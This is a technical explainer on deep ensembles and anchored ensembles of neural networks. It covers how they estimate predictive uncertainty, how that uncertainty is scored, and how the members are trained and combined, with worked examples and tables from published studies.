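# Deep ensembles and anchored ensembles: uncertainty and robustness in neural networks

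## Predictive uncertainty and how it is scored

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights, whose predictions are averaged. An anchored ensemble adds a training penalty that pulls each network's weights towards its own fixed set of random values. Both methods are meant to give a usable measure of the uncertainty in a neural network's output. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles for this purpose; until then, ensembles had been used mainly to improve accuracy. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) proposed anchored ensembles in response to critics who said that ensembles had no basis in Bayesian statistics.

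Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their predictive uncertainty needs to be scored as well as their accuracy. A doctor using a network's diagnosis wants to know how often diagnoses made with that much confidence are wrong, which the network's overall accuracy does not show.

### Data noise and model uncertainty

A network can output a probability distribution instead of a single answer. A classifier already does this, because its last layer turns raw scores into class probabilities that sum to one. For regression, where the target is a number, the network usually outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a learned variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input $x$, which together define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the target.

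Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a toy problem that shows why one variance is not enough. They drew 20 training points from $y = x^3 + \epsilon$, with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of standard deviation 3. We assume here that the 20 inputs lie between −4 and 4. At $x = 2$ the true curve equals 8, and someone who knew the curve perfectly would still miss a new observation there by about 3. This is data noise (also called aleatoric uncertainty), and more data would not remove it. At $x = 6$ the curve equals 216, but no training point is nearby. Many smooth curves pass close to the 20 points and then diverge, and the data give no reason to prefer one of them. This is model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty), and a few observations around $x = 6$ would remove most of it.

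Suppose, with made-up figures, that five networks fit the points equally well and predict 7.4, 7.8, 8.0, 8.2 and 8.6 at $x = 2$. Their variance is 0.16. Adding the data noise variance of $3^2 = 9$ gives a total standard deviation of 3.03, nearly all of it from noise. At $x = 6$ the same networks predict 120, 150, 180, 190 and 210, so their variance is 1,000 and the total standard deviation is 31.8. The average prediction, 170, is 46 too low, but an error of that size is not unusual with such a wide spread. A single network would have given one of the five predictions and a learned variance fitted only between −4 and 4. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that there is no reason to expect a learned noise estimate to hold outside the training data.

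The division between noise and model uncertainty is less clean than the example suggests. Noise is irreducible only relative to the measured inputs, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can explain part of what had looked like randomness. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that researchers have used each of the two terms for several incompatible quantities. It also shows that the usual estimate of model uncertainty can be far from the amount that more data would remove. Disagreement among the networks of an ensemble is therefore best read as a possibly poor estimate of model uncertainty.

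### Prior, posterior and weight decay

Bayesian statistics expresses model uncertainty as a probability distribution over the network's weights $w$. The prior $p(w)$ is that distribution before any data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed data $D$. Bayes' rule multiplies them and rescales, which yields the posterior, the distribution after the data:

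$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

A Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior. Every weight setting contributes its own forecast, in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m),$$

where the $w_m$ are $M$ random draws from the posterior. With millions of weights nobody can compute the integral exactly, and drawing good samples is hard too. The cheap substitute is the MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori), the single most probable weight setting under the posterior.

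Replacing the posterior with the MAP estimate discards model variance, as an example with one weight shows. Let $y = wx$ plus noise of variance 1, with a Gaussian prior on $w$ of mean 0 and variance 1, and let the only observation be $y = 2$ at $x = 1$. The likelihood peaks at $w = 2$ and the prior at $w = 0$. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance ½, so the MAP estimate is $w = 1$. Averaging over the posterior gives a prediction of 1 at $x = 1$ with model variance ½, and a prediction of 10 at $x = 10$ with model variance 50. The MAP estimate gives the same two predictions with zero model variance.

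The MAP estimate is also what most practitioners compute already, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Maximising the posterior is the same as minimising its negative logarithm. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a network function $f_w$ and a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma_p^2$ centred on zero, that quantity is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_n \big(y_n - f_w(x_n)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

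Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ turns the first term into the sum of squared errors and the second into $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\sigma_p^2$. This is squared-error training with an L2 penalty. In plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, which is why it is called weight decay. In the one-weight model, $\lambda = 1$, and $(2 - w)^2 + w^2$ is indeed smallest at $w = 1$.

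The strength of weight decay is therefore the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, so noisier data or a tighter prior calls for a stronger penalty. Pearce and colleagues write the formula for a prior with any mean, in which case the penalty applies to the weights' distance from that mean. The mean is usually set to zero, but the anchored ensemble makes a different choice.

### The Gaussian process as a reference

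Checking whether a method comes near the true posterior requires a case where the true posterior is known. Very wide networks provide one because they approach Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances given by a formula called the kernel. Given observations with Gaussian noise, the posterior has an exact closed form. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens, provided that the variance of the output weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. Later work extended the result to deep networks.

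Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, extended those results from the prior to the posterior. They proved that as the network widens, its exact posterior over functions converges to the Gaussian process posterior. They checked this on a small problem with three-hidden-layer networks of width 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At each width they drew two million weight settings from the prior and accepted or rejected each according to its likelihood, which is slow but produces exact posterior samples. The mean and variance of the predictions approached those of the Gaussian process as width grew. The posterior is Gaussian only when the noise model is, so classification has no simple closed form.

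Pearce and colleagues treat Gaussian processes as ground truth for wide networks on small problems, where exact inference is computationally feasible. However, *Beyond NNGP* (2026) shows that networks of practical width depart systematically from the Gaussian process prediction. The Gaussian process posterior is also correct only for the chosen prior, so even an exact match to it can forecast badly if the prior describes the problem poorly.

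### Scores for regression

Root mean squared error (RMSE), the oldest measure, is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted mean and the target. It ignores uncertainty because it does not depend on the predicted variance.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the variance into account. It is minus the logarithm of the probability (for a continuous target, the probability density) that the forecast gave to what happened, averaged over the test set; lower is better. For a Gaussian forecast,

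$$\text{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term grows with the predicted variance, so it penalises vague forecasts. The second divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so it penalises errors that are large relative to that variance.

Consider networks that state the same standard deviation for every test input. Their average NLL then depends only on that number and on the RMSE:

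| RMSE | Stated standard deviation | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.23 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 2.11 |

The first three networks make identical errors, and the one whose stated deviation equals its error scores best. Understating the deviation by a factor of four raises the NLL far more than overstating it by a factor of five. The last network has half the error of the first but the same NLL, because it is overconfident. NLL alone therefore cannot distinguish better predictions from better variances, so a comparison of ensembles should also report RMSE.

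Published NLL values are comparable only when they come from the same set-up, because authors drop different constants and the score depends on the target's units. The NLL formula in Valdenegro-Toro's notes omits the factor ½ and the $2\pi$, which gives the first network a score of 2.39. Converting targets from metres to centimetres adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to every NLL without changing any forecast.

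Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has its own measures. The simplest in regression is coverage, the share of targets that fall within their predicted intervals, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals. Coverage means little without the interval width, because very wide intervals can make it arbitrarily high. There are many more elaborate measures, and Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* that they often contradict one another on the same predictions, so a researcher could choose whichever measure favors a method.

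### Scores for classification

For a classifier, NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A forecast of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first class correct, gives $0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide this sum by the number of classes, which gives 0.047, but others do not, so on a problem with a hundred classes the two conventions differ by a factor of 100.

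Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not. To compute it, one sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, the probability of the top class, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

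where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ the total. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 40 have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. But a classifier that ignores its input and answers "50%" on two equally common classes has an ECE of zero.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. It splits the Brier score into miscalibration minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate the classes) plus a term that depends only on the class frequencies. Resin tested seven image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, before and after an adjustment that earlier authors had recommended for its low calibration error. Miscalibration fell to about a seventh of its original value, but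 the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy dropped from 95.1% to 89.0%. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar split that also covers NLL, so a classifier's NLL also combines miscalibration and discrimination.

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, add that ECE is a biased estimate whose bias can differ from model to model, and that it uses only the top class's probability. They also caution against comparing methods by raw NLL, because the ranking can change with the temperature. The temperature is a constant that divides a classifier's raw scores, making all its probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class comes first. They recommend fitting it for each method on held-out data before comparing NLL. Even then, log-likelihood had a correlation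 above 0.95 with accuracy across their models.

### Three kinds of test data

When test data come from the same source as the training data, a good method has low error, low NLL and confidence that matches its accuracy.

Shifted data differ from the training data, but the old labels still apply. A blurred photograph of a dog, for example, is still a photograph of a dog. Valdenegro-Toro calls this feature shift, and distinguishes it from label shift, where the frequencies of the labels change, and concept shift, where the meaning of a label changes. Because correct answers exist, every score above still works. Some loss of accuracy is expected, but confidence should fall with it so that the model stays calibrated. Good calibration on unshifted data does not guarantee this.

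An unfamiliar input belongs to none of the classes in the training data, as when a network trained on handwritten digits is given a picture of a shoe. Such inputs have no correct label, so accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE cannot be computed on them. Researchers can only check whether the network is more uncertain about them than about ordinary inputs. For classifiers, a common measure of uncertainty is entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. Researchers then often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has higher entropy than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a network that is equally uncertain about every input scores 0.5.

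The last two tests are harder to tell apart in regression. In the cubic example, $x = 6$ is far from the training data, but the curve still has a value there, so NLL can score the forecast.

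## How a deep ensemble is trained and combined

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks that requires few changes to ordinary training. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but add that the ensembles' lead over other methods narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

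For an ensemble of $M$ members, the recipe runs as follows:

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, and let the network output a probability distribution.
2. Give $M$ networks of the same architecture different random starting weights.
3. Train each network on the full training set, shuffled in its own random order. Adversarial examples (explained below) are an optional extra.
4. Average the $M$ predictive distributions.

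The default is $M = 5$. The members never interact, so five machines can train them at the same time.

### The loss and the learned variance

For a classifier, step 1 usually changes nothing, because the standard cross-entropy loss is the NLL. Regression needs a change because the usual squared-error loss trains only a mean. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a network that outputs both a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, an idea that dates from 1994, and trained it with the Gaussian NLL. Applying $\log(1 + e^z)$ to the raw variance output $z$ keeps the variance positive, and adding a small constant such as $10^{-6}$ keeps it away from zero.

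The network learns the noise variance by minimizing the loss, without being given the true noise level. If the predicted mean at a point is held fixed and misses the target by 3, the loss there is, up to a constant, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + 9/(2\sigma^2)$, which is smallest when the variance is 9. A network that varies smoothly cannot fit a separate variance to every point, so its predicted variance settles near the average squared error among similar inputs, which is a reasonable estimate of the data noise there. The estimate fails when the network is flexible enough to pass through the training points exactly. The errors then shrink to zero, the learned variance shrinks with them, and only the constant added to the variance stops the loss from falling indefinitely. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw the risk of overfitting and suggested a prior on the weights as one remedy, but left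 it for later work.

An older method omits the second output, trains several networks on squared error, and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks on a large data set of song release years. The 80% intervals contained only about 20% of the test targets, while intervals from the learned variance had close to the right coverage. The spread of squared-error networks doesn't include data noise, so it is too narrow wherever noise makes up most of the error.

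### Why every member gets all the data

Ensembles of decision trees usually use the bootstrap, in which each tree trains on its own sample of $N$ examples drawn with replacement from the $N$ available. The chance that a given example is never drawn is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e \approx 0.37$ as $N$ grows, so a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples.

Resampling the training data leaves each ensemble member with fewer distinct examples. This is worthwhile for a learner that would otherwise return the same answer every time, but neural networks already differ when only the random seed changes, and they usually gain from more data. In the experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, resampling made results worse. Another group had reported the same for accuracy alone.

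Training everyone on identical data does leave a blind spot. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) models the prediction of member $i$ as

$$\hat f_i(x) = f(x) + \epsilon_{\text{classical}} + \epsilon_{\text{optim},i},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{optim},i}$ comes from that member's own training run and $\epsilon_{\text{classical}}$ comes from the random noise in the targets. The second error has no index $i$ because every member shares it. Suppose the noise happened to push all the targets near some input up by 2. Every member would then predict about 2 too high there, and they would agree with one another while doing so. The proposed repair trains an ordinary deep ensemble first, which keeps its predictions and accuracy unchanged, and then repeats a small part of each member's training on new data to estimate the missing variance.

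### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly in whatever way most confuses the network. The recipe builds one from each training input,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(\theta; x, y)\big),$$

which moves every input feature by a small step $\varepsilon$, by default 1% of that feature's range, in the direction that raises the training loss $\ell$ (here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights). The network then trains on $x$ and $x'$ with the same target $y$. The aim is to make the predictive distribution change smoothly around the training points.

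There is limited evidence that this step helps. It helped at every ensemble size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as more networks were added. It made no significant difference on the regression benchmarks, and later work generally omits it.

### Combining the members

Classifiers are easy to combine. If three members give a class the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ensemble gives it 0.6.

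In regression the average is a mixture of $M$ Gaussians with equal weights. Its mean and variance are

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\sigma_m^2(x) + \mu_m^2(x)\big) - \mu_*^2(x).$$

Rearranging the variance gives a more useful form:

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\mu_m(x) - \mu_*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

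If three members predict means of 20, 23 and 26 for some input, with learned variances of 4, 9 and 5, the ensemble mean is 23. The average learned variance is $(4 + 9 + 5)/3 = 6$, and the disagreement, which is the variance of the three means, is $(9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6$. The total variance is 12, half of which is model uncertainty, and the standard deviation is about 3.5.

A small ensemble tends to understate the disagreement between predictions. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of members $M$ gives, on average, only $(M-1)/M$ of the variance that a very large ensemble would show, which is a third too low for three members and a fifth too low for five.

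Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also replaced the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which makes intervals easier to compute. The approximation is close when the members roughly agree, but it can be poor when they don't. Suppose two of three members predict 0 and the third predicts 30, each with variance 1. The mixture has peaks at 0 and 30, but the single Gaussian has mean 10 and variance 201, so its density is highest at 10, where no member puts any appreciable probability. If the outcome is 0, the NLL is 1.32 under the mixture and 3.82 under the single Gaussian. A published NLL for a regression ensemble therefore depends on which of the two the researchers scored.

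### Why independently trained members differ

A network's loss can be pictured as a landscape where each location is one setting of all the weights and the height is the training loss. For linear regression with enough data, the landscape is a single bowl, so every run would end at the bottom and an ensemble would be $M$ copies of one model. The landscape of a deep network has many low regions, called basins or modes, and independent runs end in different ones.

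Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves the network to a distant point in the loss landscape without changing its output. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions as well as weights. They trained two small convolutional networks and a ResNet (a deep network with shortcut connections between layers) on CIFAR-10, reaching test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They repeated parts of the study with ResNets on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes.

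"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compares independently trained networks with two kinds of variation that take less computation. The first is a series of snapshots from a single training run. The second is a set of weight settings sampled around one trained solution by taking random steps, applying dropout (randomly switching off units), or fitting a Gaussian to the weights from the last stretch of training. These samples represent the popular Bayesian approximations that describe only one basin, the low-loss region around a single solution.

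The weights of independently trained networks were almost at right angles to each other, and their predicted labels differed far more than those of snapshots from one training run. Sampling around one solution could increase disagreement only by reducing accuracy, while independent networks disagreed more without losing accuracy. The advantage of independent networks grew on harder data sets and with stronger networks.

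Fort and colleagues gave SVHN images to networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has none of the same classes. They drew five networks by each method and measured how far each network's class probabilities were from the group average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Source of the five networks | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
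| Random steps around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots of one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with a few correlated directions | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

If each of the five members were certain of a different class, the figure would be $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. Independent members are much more varied than the alternatives but still far from complete disagreement.

Fort and colleagues found that starting weights were a more important source of randomness than the shuffling of the data. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found no such ranking in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, holding the others fixed. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the shuffling varied, and 10.5% when only the rounding behaviour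 of the graphics-card software varied. Varying everything at once gave 10.7%. Averaging two networks raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points in every case.

They then changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount 32-bit precision allows. This produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources together. Training amplifies any difference, however small, so its source matters little.

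Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when a small disturbance during training sends a network to a different basin. They copied a network partway through training, disturbed the copy, and finished training both on the same data order. They then measured the barrier between the two, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between their weights. A large barrier indicates different basins. Disturbing a single weight at the very start reliably produced a large barrier, but the same disturbance 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Reordering the neurons to line the two networks up did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might change that conclusion.

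Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. This matters because people now often fine-tune one pre-trained model several times and call the results an ensemble. These members all start from the same weights, so they should differ less than members trained from scratch.

### Whether the members need separate basins

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested whether ensembles work because their members sit in different basins. They built ensembles confined to one basin with the same training budget, by training one network briefly and then branching it into five, each with its own data order. In a second version, each branch also learned to imitate a member of an ordinary deep ensemble (distillation). The table gives test accuracy in percent for a 20-layer ResNet.

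| Data set | Average member of the deep ensemble | Deep ensemble | One basin | One basin, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01 | 94.43 | 94.17 | 94.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44 | 78.15 | 75.92 | 77.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36 | 62.85 | 59.83 | 62.61 |

On the easy data set, an ensemble from one basin did nearly as well as an ensemble from several. On the two harder data sets it scored two to three points lower, and distillation recovered most of that loss. Lion and colleagues concluded that a single basin contains enough variety for a strong ensemble, but that training does not find it without information from other basins.

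Part of the recovery comes from distillation improving each network on its own. On CIFAR-100 the average distilled branch reached 75.33%, so averaging five of them added only 2.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary deep ensemble. For a fair comparison, Lion and colleagues also trained a deep ensemble's members by distillation, and that ensemble scored 78.42%. A wider gap remained for vision transformers on Tiny ImageNet, where the distilled single-basin ensemble scored 42.3% and the deep ensemble 44.1%.

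Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, measured the share of cases in which two networks gave the same wrong answer. It was 0.197 for ResNets from one basin, whose averaged predictions were 72.2% accurate, and 0.105 for ResNets with different starting weights, whose averaged predictions were 78.2% accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the networks from one basin were interpolations between two models trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10, whereas the networks with different starting weights were all trained on the same half. For a network with one hidden layer, the difference in accuracy shrank to 1.4 points.

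Sharing weights between ensemble members can remove almost all the variety among them. BatchEnsemble, a method designed to save memory, keeps one shared set of weights and gives each member only small multipliers. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared four such members with a four-member deep ensemble, using a small fully connected network on MNIST. The BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and made almost identical predictions on ordinary, shifted and unfamiliar inputs, while the deep ensemble's members differed in both weights and predictions.

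### How many members

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size on ImageNet with an Inception network, without adversarial training. Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the class predicted as most probable is wrong.

| Members | Top-1 error (%) | NLL | Brier score (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 0.836 | 0.286 |
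| 5 | 19.1 | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Going from one network to five cut the error by 3.1 points. Five more networks cut it by another 0.4.

The shape of this curve follows from a little algebra. Write $p_m$ for the class probabilities of member $m$, $\bar p$ for their average, and $y$ for the outcome, coded as in the Brier score. Then

$$\lVert \bar p - y \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - y \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - \bar p \rVert^2.$$

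The ensemble's Brier score equals the average score of its members minus their disagreement. McAfee and Barnes (2025) use this identity in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* and also state the general rule that, for convex losses such as NLL and the Brier score, the ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member. The rule applies only to the true average of the members' distributions, and it can fail in regression when that average is summarized as a single Gaussian.

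If the members are independent draws from the same training procedure, the expected Brier score of $M$ of them is

$$B_M = B_\infty + \frac{B_1 - B_\infty}{M},$$

where $B_\infty$ is the score of an unlimited ensemble. The ImageNet scores for one and two members give $B_\infty \approx 0.271$ (× 10⁻³). The formula then predicts 0.286 for three members, 0.280 for five and 0.276 for ten, and the measured values are 0.286, 0.280 and 0.275. Five members therefore collect 80% of the improvement that any number could bring, and ten collect 90%. NLL follows the same curve approximately.

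McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict the state of El Niño up to 24 months ahead, and skill also levelled off, at about 10 to 20 members. Gillis and Trappenberg report that five members is common in practice. They also cite *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) as finding that much of the benefit is available with less computation.

Adding members to an ensemble averages away the error that varies between training runs, but not the error that all runs share, which is large. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, each network misclassified about 10% of CIFAR-10 images. A formula from Fort and colleagues implies that two such networks would disagree on 18.9% of images if their mistakes were independent, but the measured disagreement was 10.7%. Both networks must therefore have been wrong together on at least 4.6% of images, compared with 1% if their mistakes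 were independent.

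## How an anchored ensemble is trained

An anchored ensemble keeps most of the deep ensemble recipe. What changes is the loss, which penalises each member for moving its weights away from its anchor. Pearce and colleagues give the procedure for an ensemble of $M$ members:

1. Choose a Gaussian prior over the weights, with its own variance for each layer and usually a mean of zero.
2. For regression, estimate the variance of the data noise.
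3. Draw $M$ anchors from the prior. An anchor has one value for every weight and stays fixed.
4. Give each member random starting weights that have nothing to do with its anchor.
5. Train each member on the full training set with the anchored loss.
6. Average the predictions. For regression, add the noise variance to the variance among the members.

### The loss and its penalty

In regression, member $j$ minimises

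$$\text{Loss}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_n - f_{w_j}(x_n)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_i\,(w_{j,i} - a_{j,i})^2, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_{p,i}^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $w_{j,i}$ is the member's $i$-th weight and $a_{j,i}$ is the anchor value for that weight. The coefficient $\gamma_i$ is the noise variance $\sigma^2$ divided by that weight's prior variance $\sigma_{p,i}^2$, the same ratio that sets the strength of weight decay. Pearce and colleagues put these coefficients in a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ and write the penalty as $\frac{1}{N}\lVert \Gamma^{1/2}(w_j - a_j)\rVert^2$. This notation allows every weight its own coefficient, but in practice all the weights in a layer share one.

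Their settings for a data set on the strength of concrete (1,030 samples, eight inputs, 50 hidden units) show how much the coefficients can differ. The noise variance was 0.05. The prior variance was 5 for the weights entering the hidden layer and 0.02 for those leaving it, so $\gamma$ is 0.01 for the input weights and 2.5 for the output weights. Moving an output weight 0.1 from its anchor therefore adds as much to the penalty as moving an input weight 1.58 from its anchor. Both moves are about 0.7 prior standard deviations, and the penalty depends on distance in those units.

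The penalty is divided by $N$ because the squared errors are averaged over the training set. When training uses small batches, $N$ must still be the size of the whole training set. Pearce and colleagues used batches of 64 on the concrete data, where dividing by the batch size instead would make the penalty about 14 times too strong.

For classification, cross-entropy replaces the squared error:

$$\text{Loss}_j = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} y_{n,c}\log p_{j,c}(x_n) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_i\,(w_{j,i} - a_{j,i})^2, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{1}{2\sigma_{p,i}^2}.$$

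The label $y_{n,c}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{j,c}$ is the probability that member $j$ gives to that class. No noise variance appears because the class probabilities already describe the randomness of the labels. The ½ comes from the logarithm of the Gaussian prior and remains because cross-entropy needs no rescaling by $2\sigma^2$. The right coefficient can therefore differ between implementations, depending on which constants the training code has dropped from the likelihood.

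### Setting the prior and the noise

A network with one hidden layer requires choosing four prior variances and a noise variance. Pearce and colleagues reduced these to two free values, the noise variance and the prior variance of the hidden biases. They set the prior variance of the input weights to the bias variance divided by the number of inputs, and that of the output weights to one over the number of hidden units. The second rule keeps the spread of the prior's predictions the same at any network width, and is also the condition under which a wide network approaches a Gaussian process.

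They used that connection to tune the two numbers without training any networks. They split the data once, into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and ran a grid search with the matching Gaussian process, cutting the training part to 2,000 points when the data set was large. They then used the best values in the ensemble. Only the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs (passes through the training data) and decay rate needed a search that involved training networks.

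### Combining the members

Anchored ensembles combine classifiers the same way deep ensembles do. For regression, the original method differs in two ways. Each network outputs only a mean, and the noise variance is the same for every input. The variance among the members is calculated with the divisor $M - 1$ instead of $M$, which corrects the tendency of small ensembles to understate disagreement. In the earlier example of three members that predict 20, 23 and 26 with a noise variance of 6, the total variance becomes $18/2 + 6 = 15$ instead of 12.

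Pearce and colleagues used five to ten members. They argue that a few draws are enough, even though each network is a single draw from a distribution over thousands or millions of weights, because only the distribution of the output matters, and the output is a single number however many inputs the network has. This somewhat overstates the accuracy of a small ensemble. With Gaussian predictions, the standard deviation estimated from five members is typically off by about a third, and from ten members by about a quarter.

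### Three centres for one penalty

Setting $\gamma_i = 0$ gives an unregularised ensemble, and setting $a_{j,i} = 0$ gives a zero-centred one. An anchored ensemble has the same data term and penalty strength as a zero-centred ensemble, but the penalty is centred at a different point for each member.

In the one-weight model from the first section, the data are a single observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$, and the noise and prior variances are both 1. The anchored loss is $(2 - w)^2 + (w - a)^2$, which is smallest at $w = 1 + a/2$. If three members draw the anchors −1.2, 0.2 and 1.0, their trained weights are 0.4, 1.1 and 1.5.

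| Ensemble | Penalty | Weights of the three members | Predictions at $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | none | 2, 2, 2 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Zero-centred | $w^2$ | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Anchored | $(w - a)^2$ | 0.4, 1.1, 1.5 | 4, 11, 15 |

The anchored members' predictions average 10, the exact Bayesian prediction, and their spread approximates the posterior's. The other two ensembles have no spread.

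This model exaggerates the contrast because its loss, unlike a real network's, has a single minimum. Pearce and colleagues made the comparison with ten networks of 1,000 hidden units each, trained on 20 points from a noisy sine curve, with the last point shifted to make it a slight outlier. The unregularised members differed from one another but overfitted the data. The zero-centred members were nearly alike, and Pearce and colleagues later noted that random starting weights and random batches did not make them more varied. The anchored ensemble looked much like the exact Gaussian process, but this is a judgement by eye on one small problem. The anchored networks and the Gaussian process also shared a prior, so they should look alike if the method works.

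Pearce and colleagues regard the unregularised ensemble as the closest to a deep ensemble, but that depends on whether the deep ensemble is trained with weight decay. The recipe in the previous section doesn't specify a regularisation penalty, and adding ordinary weight decay to it produces a zero-centred ensemble.

### Why members do not start at their anchors

In the first version of the method, Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, used each member's starting weights as its anchor, which is convenient because one random draw provides both. The later version separates the anchor from the starting weights because, Pearce and colleagues write, doing so "benefited experiments". They give no figures for the benefit.

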